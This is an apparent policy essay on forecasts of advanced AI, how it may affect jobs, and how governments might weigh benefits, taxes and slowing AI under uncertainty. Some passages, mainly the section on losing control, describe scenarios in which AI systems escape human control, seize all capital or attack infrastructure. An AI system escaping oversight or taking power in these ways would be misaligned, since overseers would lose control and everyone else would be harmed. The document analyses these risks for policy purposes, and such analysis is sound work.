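METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time. In May 2026 it published results for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The length was 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 per cent success and at least 16 hours at 50 per cent. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so when a model completes most of them, the researchers can't tell where it would start to fail.

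Longer tasks would extend the scale, but nobody knows how long a task an AI system must manage before it can replace a company's programmers. The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In the simple version of its method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift was 2 in mid-2026, that the doubling time is five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

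The result depends on the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though programmers who relied most on AI may have declined to take part. A starting uplift of 1.2 would push the date back to spring 2029. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, each of these waits would be twice as long.

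Even an accurate forecast of when the automated coder will arrive would not settle how it will affect the economy. METR (2025) acknowledges significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research ability imply, since some people expect AI that automates its own development to transform the economy and others doubt it. Test tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, whereas a programmer may spend a day finding out what a customer wants and persuading a colleague to approve the change. A high test score is little evidence that AI can do either.

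### How earlier forecasts fared

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. He was wrong by decades at least. Some recent forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI would progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete tasks that take people 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days after the survey began, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for the model Mythos.

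The AI Futures Project has compared events so far with *AI 2027*, its detailed 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. It finds that AI has progressed at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. That is a good result for so specific a prediction, even though the group assessed its own work. Its largest error was about politics, where it expected AI to rank much higher among the public's concerns than one survey suggests it does. The group's forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but dates that move in both directions within two years should be read with a wide margin of error.

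Forecasters of job loss have more often been too early. Examples include the activists who warned President Johnson in 1964 and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also do other work and take responsibility for the diagnosis. A few cases can't establish a rule, but these suggest that a forecaster can be roughly right about what software will be able to do and still be wrong about whether it will replace the people doing the job.

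### Two warnings from inside the field

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, based his warning of 22 November 2026 on the claim that AI's remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). His main evidence was the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he considers AI research much less intellectually demanding than that proof, and so expects AI to automate the research and improve itself. He gave no date for superintelligence, but wrote that what people do over the next year will have great consequences.

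The proof now looks stronger than it did at first. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that the proof has passed several important computer checks and that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. But Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who announced it, says he guided the AI through it (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). His guidance makes the proof weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

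The main weakness of Wang's argument is that know-how, plumbing and experimentation may take a long time. Much the same things delayed the electrification of factories. One could accept everything he says about intelligence and still expect AI to take decades to surpass people in every field. Wang can point to coding as a counterexample. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, recalls that in December 2024 models began solving the hardest problems in a school mathematics competition, and that they became capable general-purpose assistants over the following two years. However, coding was probably an easy case, because programmers build AI and can test a program within seconds, while a new drug takes years to test, however clever its designer.

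According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. The next day Wang wrote that the path "is not inevitable" and that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to make it safer. As the head of a laboratory, Wang benefits if investors think superintelligence is close but risks regulation by calling it dangerous, so his motives are a poor guide to whether he is right.

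Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, gave a more alarming forecast in an open letter to his family before Thanksgiving. *Worse than Covid?* (2026) quotes him as "not sure that we will live to the next" one. He estimated a chance of around 20 per cent that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, and advised his relatives to store two weeks of food and water and some cash. Sakshi Post's *AI's Rapid Growth Raises Fears Over Jobs, Safety and Humanity's Future* reports that he feared AI would attack critical infrastructure, criminals would use it to develop biological weapons, and governments would let machines make too many decisions. He also expected AI to take almost all jobs within ten years. In an earlier interview for Net.hr's *Hrvat iz Metkovića čuva čovječanstvo*, he had said that there might not be a single occupation left in ten years.

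Jurkovic tests AI for a living, so his opinion deserves more weight than a stranger's, but it is a personal judgement and not a finding by METR. He has also worked with the AI Futures Project, so the official shouldn't count his forecast and the group's as two independent opinions. It is unclear what his 20 per cent covers, since a long blackout or a new epidemic could cancel Christmas without being a catastrophe as defined here. He thinks a quiet 2027 is 80 per cent likely, so one would not refute him. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a clearer but still very high figure on X, where he wrote that there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade.

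### What economists expect to happen to jobs

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate 47 per cent and the rapid 14 per cent.

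The table shows the median economist's forecasts for the United States, first overall and then on the assumption that progress is rapid.

| Measure | Starting point | 2030 overall | 2030 rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
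| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

In the rapid scenario for 2050, unemployment would be 6 per cent, but only about 52 per cent of adults would have a job, compared with 60 per cent in early 2025. Some of the decline comes from an ageing population. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the lost jobs to AI, mainly by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one.

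The economists surveyed expect that workers as a group would still earn more under rapid AI progress than in the overall forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, puts American output in 2050 at $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. Workers would receive about $24.6 trillion in the rapid scenario and $21.9 trillion in the overall forecast. In the terms of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the economists expect output to grow enough to outweigh labour's smaller share. They therefore don't predict the collapse in total wages that would deprive a government of tax revenue, although those wages could go to fewer people.

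The economists were very uncertain about these medians. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80 per cent range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 per cent. At the top of that range, AI would hardly have affected employment, while at the bottom tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' estimates and found about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45 per cent in this scenario. Multiplying that by the 14 per cent chance of rapid progress gives about 2 per cent. An official would have to add to this the possibility that rapid progress comes after 2030. Some economists also mentioned unrest, social collapse and war as extreme possibilities, but Karger and colleagues did not ask how likely they were.

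The economists most often said that AI that surpasses people at most tasks would change so little because firms would be slow to adopt it. Even with rapid progress, they expected people to use generative AI in only 24 per cent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 per cent in 2024. They may have underestimated how differently firms would behave if software could run whole departments without help. Another reason for caution is that only about 3 per cent of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

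Two well-known individual forecasts fall on either side of these medians. Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. A rise from 4 to 10 per cent would put about 10 million more people out of work, roughly the number of jobs that the economists expected AI to eliminate by 2050 if progress was rapid. The AI professionals in the survey were more pessimistic than the economists, but even they forecast only 8 per cent unemployment in 2050 in that scenario. Unemployment was still 4 per cent in November 2026, though the period Amodei's forecast covers has more than three years left.

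Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He expected that within ten years firms could profitably use AI for a little under 5 per cent of the economy's work, and that it would cut the cost of that work by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade. He based the calculation on what AI could do at the time, so it would not apply to a much more capable system. He was also forecasting productivity rather than jobs, and in his model with Restrepo, automation that saves firms little money is the kind most likely to hurt workers.

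Amodei and Acemoglu seem to disagree mainly about how good AI will become, and the economist Tom Cunningham has argued that this is true of the debate in general. But when Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, they found that long-run forecasts differed mostly because the economists disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. The result depends on the economists having imagined much the same AI when they read each scenario. If it is right, an official could know exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still be unsure how many people will have jobs.

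### Which comes first

The forecasts of superintelligence and job loss are linked, because better AI makes both more likely. In the earlier worked example, superintelligence and severe disruption both happen by 2050 in 24 of every 100 possible futures. That figure doesn't show which comes first, or whether the disruption comes early enough to be a useful warning of superintelligence.

Suppose that in a third of the cases where both happen, mass job loss comes at least five years before superintelligence, and in the rest it comes later. Out of 100 possible futures, superintelligence arrives by 2050 in 30, but mass job loss gives at least five years' notice in only 8 of those. Mass job loss also occurs in 21 futures where superintelligence does not arrive by 2050. On these invented numbers, mass job loss is a poor early warning of superintelligence, because it usually comes too late and often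 occurs when superintelligence does not follow by 2050.

Heavy job loss could come without superintelligence if AI became cheap and competent at ordinary office work and then improved slowly or not at all. Society would see the damage build up over years and have time to respond to each stage. But voters might dismiss a correct warning of superintelligence if it followed a decade in which every round of redundancies had come with similar warnings that proved wrong.

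Superintelligence could also come before heavy job loss, and the economists' belief in slow adoption makes this order more plausible. AI companies can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it, whereas a hospital or an insurer may take years to adopt it. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers and engineers, so they could automate all of that work without visibly changing national unemployment. Jurkovic's forecasts follow the same order, with a serious risk of disaster within about a year and the loss of almost all jobs within ten. Any warning would then have to come from tests of AI, from accidents or from the companies themselves. Some respondents in Karger and colleagues' survey thought that governments were unlikely to act soon because AI had not yet caused enough disruption, but if superintelligence came first, a government that waited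 for disruption would act too late.

If superintelligence and mass job loss came together, the job losses would be a real sign that superintelligence was coming but would leave little time to act on it. In the fastest of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after about three years. A government would then have to find money for millions of displaced people while deciding whether to let companies build a superintelligence.

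## Choosing and preparing when forecasts disagree

The official has to give her advice before the forecasters agree, because some of the measures she might recommend take years to set up. She could settle on one set of probabilities and act on it, use a decision rule that needs no probabilities, or use a method for finding out which disagreements affect the decision.

### A table of losses

Suppose she has narrowed her advice to three options: the government can wait, strengthen institutions, or slow the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Strengthening institutions could include improving unemployment benefits and finding revenue that doesn't depend on wages. The result of each option depends on whether automation is mild, automation is heavy, or superintelligence arrives. The losses below are invented and include those the measures themselves cause.

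| Action | Mild automation | Heavy automation | Superintelligence | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Strengthen institutions | 5 | 15 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Slow frontier AI | 20 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

The usual rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance, and mild and heavy automation have 45 per cent each. The expected loss from strengthening institutions is 0.45 × 5 + 0.45 × 15 + 0.1 × 80, or 17. It is about 25 for slowing AI and 28 for waiting, so strengthening institutions is the best option under this rule.

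Let p be the chance of superintelligence, with the remaining probability still split equally. The expected loss is 20 + 80p from waiting, 10 + 70p from strengthening and 22.5 + 27.5p from slowing. Strengthening therefore beats waiting at every value of p, and slowing beats strengthening once p is above about 29 per cent. The official's estimate of 30 per cent is almost exactly at that crossover, while the sceptic's 3 per cent is far below it. They disagree about slowing AI but can agree that waiting is a mistake. Waiting is defensible only for someone who is more than 80 per cent sure that automation will be mild.

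Worst-case choice does not use probabilities. The government picks the action whose largest possible loss is smallest, which is slowing AI, with a largest loss of 50. The weakness of this rule is that the government would still slow AI if the probability of superintelligence were one in a billion, or if slowing AI led to a loss of 49 in both of the other states.

Minimax regret also needs no probabilities, but it considers the losses from each action even when the worst doesn't happen. An action's regret is the difference between its loss and the loss from the best action in the same scenario. If automation is mild, waiting would have caused no loss, so a government that slowed AI has a regret of 20. If superintelligence arrives, slowing AI was the best action, so a government that only strengthened institutions has a regret of 80 − 50, or 30. The rule picks the action whose largest regret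 is smallest, which is again slowing AI.

This result depends on the loss from slowing AI when automation is mild. If that loss were 40 instead of 20, the largest regret from slowing would be 40, and strengthening institutions would be the better choice under the rule. The official would then need to estimate how much a delay would reduce growth and medical progress, which is hard but probably easier than estimating the chance of superintelligence.

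Oddly, an option nobody takes can change the advice from minimax regret. Suppose slowing AI does lead to a loss of 40 in the mild state, and a total ban on AI research, with losses of 60, 60 and 20, is added to the options. The ban's largest regret is 60, so it is not chosen. But its low loss under superintelligence raises the largest regret from strengthening institutions from 30 to 60, and slowing AI becomes the recommended option again. An official who uses the rule should therefore check that the list of options is sensible.

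### Should anyone calculate expected values for catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to using expected value for this kind of decision. They accept it as a useful theoretical tool but think researchers apply it where it works worst, to catastrophes with low and very uncertain probabilities. An estimate such as Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century looks scientific to the public, but nobody can check its accuracy. The calculation also needs a value for each outcome, so a figure that looks objective may hide one person's moral views.

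Their other objection concerns enormous stakes. They cite Bostrom, who supposes a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future and calculates that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth far more than saving a billion lives today. Someone who reasons this way can be exploited, as in the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that its expected value exceeds the wallet's.

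People who worry about AI usually reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging that the chance of artificial general intelligence this century is far from tiny, so they don't need to rely on astronomical stakes. Cremer and Kemp answer that this works only for AI, and only if one trusts the estimates. The reply is good enough for the official because she is writing about AI, the largest loss in her table is 100, and her advice changes at a 29 per cent chance.

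The estimates remain as uncertain as before, so the problem of false precision remains. The best defence of expected value here is that choosing without stating a probability still implies a judgement about it. A minister who accepts the losses in the table and prefers strengthening institutions to slowing AI is acting as though superintelligence had less than a 29 per cent chance, whether or not he mentions a figure. Writing the figure down at least lets other people argue with it. But the losses are as open to doubt as the probabilities, so the official should vary both before she relies on the answer.

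Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility test to separate risks that deserve serious attention from mere speculation. Bales similarly compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who examine any failure plausible enough to matter without first proving that it will happen. Such a test can show that a risk deserves study, but not how much a government should give up to reduce it.

### Testing plans against many futures

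*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers devised for deep uncertainty. Analysts using it start with a plan, whereas they usually predict the future first and then look for the best plan. They run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

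In 2005, for example, a water agency in southern California planned to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but its plan ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 scenarios, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20 per cent more than the original estimate. In the expensive scenarios, rainfall fell by at least a tenth, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Any one of these alone did little harm. The agency's managers therefore had to agree only on whether all three were likely enough to occur together to be worth guarding against, not on a climate forecast.

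Making the plan adaptive helped most. If the agency took the same first steps but checked supply and demand every five years and acted when the gap passed a set threshold, the number of expensive cases fell from nearly 120 to about 30.

The same idea applies to the official's table. Suppose the government strengthens institutions now and slows AI only if tests or accidents show that superintelligence is close. Suppose also that a timely warning comes in half the cases where superintelligence is on its way, and that slowing AI then still limits the loss to 50. The average loss in the superintelligence state falls from 80 to 65. Slowing AI immediately is now the better choice only if the chance of superintelligence is above about 45 per cent, compared with 29 per cent before. Better tests of AI would therefore help people who disagree about the forecast agree on a plan.

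The example assumes that the official's government will act on any warning it receives. If it would act on only half of them, the crossover would fall from 45 to about 36 per cent. Assumptions of this kind can decide the result. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government shared insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Two government bodies assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack, and concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption reversed the conclusion.

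The government could also strengthen institutions and slow AI at the same time. Doing both would lose about 25 if automation stayed mild, so this suits people who think superintelligence is fairly likely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something closer to the adaptive plan, in which the United States would concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its options open, without trying to win a race or restrict progress.

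### Budget cuts and unrest

A proposal to "strengthen institutions" is useful only if it specifies what the government would do and there is evidence that it works. The most relevant evidence about welfare comes from governments that cut support. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and Anarchy*, compared budgets with unrest in European countries between 1919 and 2008, counting riots, demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions. Unrest was more common when governments cut spending, while tax rises had only small effects that could be due to chance. Economic downturns did not explain the pattern. Countries with stronger limits on executive power had less unrest after cuts.

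This is a correlation across very different countries and periods, and governments that have to cut their budgets are often in other trouble too. Still, it is directly relevant to a government that loses wage taxes to automation. On this evidence, raising other taxes would be safer than cutting benefits.

Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, studied the welfare cuts that the British government began in 2010. People and districts that lost more from the cuts moved further towards the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, and were more likely to support leaving. Fetzer concludes that Remain could have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts. Leave won by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent, so a shift of two points would have changed the result. The claim that robots elected Donald Trump similarly depends on a small shift in a close vote. Fetzer could follow the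 same individuals before and after the cuts, so the evidence that the cuts increased political discontent is stronger than the evidence that they decided the vote.

Neither study shows that adding support would calm a country whose workers were losing their jobs to AI. It might, since during the Swing riots machines led to fewer riots where poor relief was more generous. But people may resent losing a benefit more than they appreciate gaining one of the same size.

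### Basic income

Trials of basic income, a regular payment with no conditions attached, test the effect of adding support. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reviews the research and reports that the payments generally improve well-being and income security and do little to discourage work. No country has adopted a permanent scheme.

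In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 560 euros a month to 2,000 unemployed people chosen at random. They worked slightly more than the control group and reported better well-being and more trust in institutions, although most people in both groups did not answer the survey. In a later American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little less than a control group who received $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman et al., 2024) found that the money had little effect on recipients' politics. The two trials therefore give conflicting evidence on whether cash helps institutions as well as its recipients.

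Trials also leave out the hardest part of the problem, because the recipients lived in economies where most people still had jobs, they knew the payments would stop, and somebody else paid for them. If wages collapsed, a basic income could still support people, but the money would have to come from something other than wages. Growiec and colleagues point out that an equal payment to everyone doesn't by itself change the gaps between incomes, so its effect on them depends on who pays for it. A payment fixed in cash would also matter less and less in a fast-growing economy, and owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against raising it.

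### Taxes for an economy with low wages

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how much a government could raise from wages as labour's share of income falls. A tax on labour can raise at most s/(1 + εs) as a share of output, where s is labour's share and ε measures how strongly pay affects how much people choose to work. Raising the tax rate past the point that yields this maximum would bring in less money, because people would work less.

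Suppose ε is 0.5. When labour receives 60 per cent of income, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 per cent of output. When labour receives 30 per cent, the maximum is 26 per cent, and the government has to tax wages at 87 per cent to get it. When labour receives 10 per cent, the maximum is under 10 per cent. American taxes of all kinds raise about 25 per cent of output, so if labour's share fell below roughly 29 per cent, no tax on wages could replace them. Output might have grown so much by then that the revenue was still large in dollars, but it would be small compared with the incomes of the people who owned the machines.

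Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption while people are still the main consumers. A 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off levy of 20 per cent on existing wealth. It therefore reaches rich owners who earn no wages, once they spend their money. It also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. Someone with $125 can buy $100 worth of goods today or, if she invests the money and it doubles, $200 worth later. An annual tax on profits would reduce her return and give her less reason to invest. To replace all American taxes, a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 per cent, and evasion would be a serious problem at that rate.

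Such a tax would still raise revenue if wages collapsed, as long as the owners of AI spent their incomes. It would raise little if they, or the AI systems themselves, reinvested nearly everything in more computers. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would have the government tax AI capital directly, taking a share each year and leaving the rest to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year. Under other plausible assumptions, it is about 11 per cent.

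Growiec and colleagues give priority to policies on capital. They argue that once AI can do all essential tasks, software will be so abundant that it earns almost nothing, and nearly all income will go to owners of the scarce machines it runs on. Only taxing those machines or sharing their ownership would then reduce inequality for long. Growiec and colleagues differ from Korinek and Lockwood partly because they leave out how people decide to save and invest, and Korinek and Lockwood find that the harm from taxing capital comes through those decisions. Growiec and colleagues also warn that owners may move their capital abroad, so a country that acted alone in taxing it might collect little.

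Many proposals are for narrower taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favours a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood would support taxing consumers' use of AI this way but not firms' use, because that would discourage production. If Growiec and colleagues are right that AI software will eventually earn almost nothing, a token tax would help at first but eventually have little effect.

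*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start considering manual jobs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the sceptics' view that robot taxes are hard to define, administer and justify. For example, a self-service till displaces a cashier, but few people would call it a robot.

Public ownership of shares in AI companies seems more robust than any of these taxes. If a national fund owned a tenth of the industry and AI stalled, it would earn modest returns. If AI took over most work, the fund would grow just as revenue from wage taxes shrank. Korinek and Lockwood therefore describe public ownership as insurance against uncertainty about AI. The government could keep the shares or give every citizen a stake. Growiec and colleagues add that citizens should not be able to sell their stakes, since poorer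 people would sell first and the ownership of capital would become concentrated again. The main risks are that the government pays too much for the shares or is too lenient with an industry it partly owns.

Brookings' *Public finance in the age of AI*, an earlier version of Korinek and Lockwood's paper, discloses that Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council. Anthropic had no say in the analysis, and it has little to gain from a tax on consumers' use of AI.

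Many countries already have a value added tax, which Korinek and Lockwood think could raise a much larger share of revenue. But Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that past innovations in taxation were sometimes belated responses to changes in the economy. If AI changes the economy within a few years, a country that waits for its revenue to disappear may have to cut spending while it debates how to replace it.

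### Benefits that start automatically

A parliament can avoid some of that delay by deciding in advance what will happen if the labour market deteriorates. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommend policies with built-in responses to events. Their example is a climate policy with a safety valve, which cuts emissions without letting the cost rise too high. Unemployment insurance in the United States already works in a similar way, paying benefits for longer in states where unemployment passes certain thresholds.

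Choosing the right number to watch is difficult. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households whenever the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. American unemployment crossed that line in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed, so automatic payments would have gone out by mistake. The government could have afforded that mistake, and it could reduce the cost of such mistakes by starting with small payments and raising them if the figures stayed bad.

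A trigger based on unemployment could also miss displacement by AI entirely, because unemployment figures exclude people who have given up looking for work, as many would in the economists' rapid scenario for 2050. The share of people aged 25 to 54 in work would be a better measure, since it counts those people as out of work and is less affected by ageing. It would still miss the young people whom firms have stopped hiring, so a separate trigger for them would make sense. A government could not determine from these figures whether AI was the cause, but people would need help either way.

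If wages collapsed, the triggers would work as intended, and the benefits would be enormously expensive. Payments would rise just as revenue from wage taxes fell, so a parliament that legislates for the benefit should also legislate for a tax to fund it. If superintelligence arrived before mass job loss, the benefits would never start. The decision to slow AI therefore needs its own trigger, such as a result in tests of AI capabilities.

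### If people lose control of AI

Most of these measures depend on people remaining in charge. Growiec and colleagues describe two scenarios in which they do not. In the first, AI systems own property and run businesses but respect human property. People could still tax and redistribute income within their own part of the economy, but that part would shrink relative to the whole. In the second, AI systems take all the capital, human incomes depend entirely on what the systems allow, and redistribution becomes "irrelevant".

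Korinek and Lockwood's harvest tax does not solve this problem. In their model, an AI system owns all the capital and pursues its own goals but pays whatever tax the government sets. A system that had escaped human control would have no obvious reason to pay, so the tax works only if people have kept control by other means. Public ownership also depends on that control, because shares have no value unless somebody can enforce the owners' rights.

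Better benefits and fairer taxes can therefore help with superintelligence only before it arrives, by keeping a society calm and trusting enough to recognise the danger and act on it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some preparation is possible only then, including agreeing to share power and reforming slow-moving institutions. In its thought experiment, the events of the last century happen ten times faster. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, which is too little time to reform a government department.

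Slowing AI is the only measure in the table that acts on the hazard itself. Cremer and Kemp complain that existential risk researchers dismiss this option too quickly. They point out that after the United States tried to use weather modification as a weapon in the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned the practice and seems to have stopped further research. The precedent is encouraging but weak, because changing the weather was never as profitable or as useful to armies as AI is. Once a system had escaped, slowing the development of its successors might help little.

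### What preparation costs

Measures against catastrophe can themselves do harm, a danger Cremer and Kemp call response risk. Their example is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and still relies on for much of its surveillance. A government that enforced a limit on AI by watching every large computer might keep those powers after the danger had passed. That would add to the loss from slowing AI, even if automation turned out to be mild. Response risk is also a reason to write the rules before an emergency, with an expiry date and court oversight.

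Work on jobs and taxes could also take money and attention away from making AI safe. In the earlier worked example, the risk of catastrophe up to 2050 was 5.9 per cent. If a programme of benefits and retraining halved the chance of severe disruption, whether or not superintelligence arrived, that risk would fall to about 4.5 per cent. Safety research would have to cut the danger from superintelligence by about a quarter to achieve the same reduction. But if a superintelligence would overwhelm an orderly society as easily as a disordered one, the programme would lower the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points. Safety research could then match it by cutting the danger from superintelligence by less than 4 per cent.

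The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether a well-run society would cope better with a superintelligence, which can't be learned from forecasts of dates. It also depends on price, because a national benefits programme costs vastly more than a research programme. A government that has spent almost nothing on safety could probably do more good by spending its next million there. The two kinds of work mostly need different people, such as tax form designers and AI model testers, but they compete for politicians' time. A parliament that spends a year on a robot tax may not get round to a law on AI testing.

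The remaining drawback is that the preparation may prove unnecessary. In the table, strengthening institutions wastes 5 if automation is mild, while slowing AI wastes 20. Part of what the official calls waste would be useful anyway. A benefits office that can pay a million new claimants within a month would help in an ordinary recession, and a tax system with less evasion would raise more money in any year. Delaying AI has fewer such benefits. If the systems would have been safe, people wait longer for whatever good they would have done, and patients who need a new drug during the delay can't recover the time they lose.

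Reversible measures are safer for the same reason. A government can sell shares in AI companies or lower a consumption tax if the economy changes little. Dismantling a surveillance agency, or reviving an industry whose engineers had moved abroad, would be harder. If a warning proves unnecessary, voters who paid for the preparations may also refuse to pay for the next ones.
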